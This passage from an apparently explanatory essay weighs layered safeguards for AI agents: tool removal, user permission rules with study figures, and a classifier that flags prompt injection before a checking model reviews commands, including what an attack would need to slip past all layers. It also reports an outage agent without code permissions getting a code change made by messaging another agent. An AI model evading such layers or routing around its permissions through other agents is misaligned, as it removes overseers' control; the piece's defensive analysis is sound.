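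Similarly, Clinton advises a company whose worst fear is an agent deleting the production database to remove the delete function from the agent's tools. If an assistant handles email and reads search results, he recommends letting it create drafts but not automatically send them outside the company. He also warns that an agent with a browser or a command line may reach the same function another way, so the database itself has to block the request.

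### Whether more layers help

Extra layers have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Each layer is more software to maintain, with its own credentials and perhaps its own log. Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for mechanisms small enough to inspect is a reason not to stack models. When a request fails, staff have to work out which layer blocked it, and they may loosen the wrong one.

Layers can also make people feel safer than they are. Yan's third group wrote their own rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions (39.6%), fewer than the people who had no rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yet they felt about as much in control as the other groups. Trębacz and colleagues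 call over-reliance on their code reviewer a serious risk, since a team may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

The case for layered checks is strongest when getting past one makes the next harder to get past. In auto mode, Anthropic uses a small classifier to scan web pages, files and tool results before the agent reads them. If the classifier detects a possible injection, it adds a warning to the agent's context. The checking model later evaluates the agent's command without having read that content. A successful attack needs text that the classifier doesn't flag, that still diverts the agent, and that leads to a command that looks legitimate on its own.

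Layers also help when a designer has misjudged what an agent can do. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigated outages. It could read logs, post messages and draft documents but had no permission to change code. In November 2025 his team moved it to a newer model without changing its tools or instructions. During an incident, before any human had joined, it found the cause and messaged another agent that could write code to ask for a fix. Restricting the first agent's permissions had not kept it from causing a code change, but the second agent's work always required human review, so a person reviewed the fix before it reached production.
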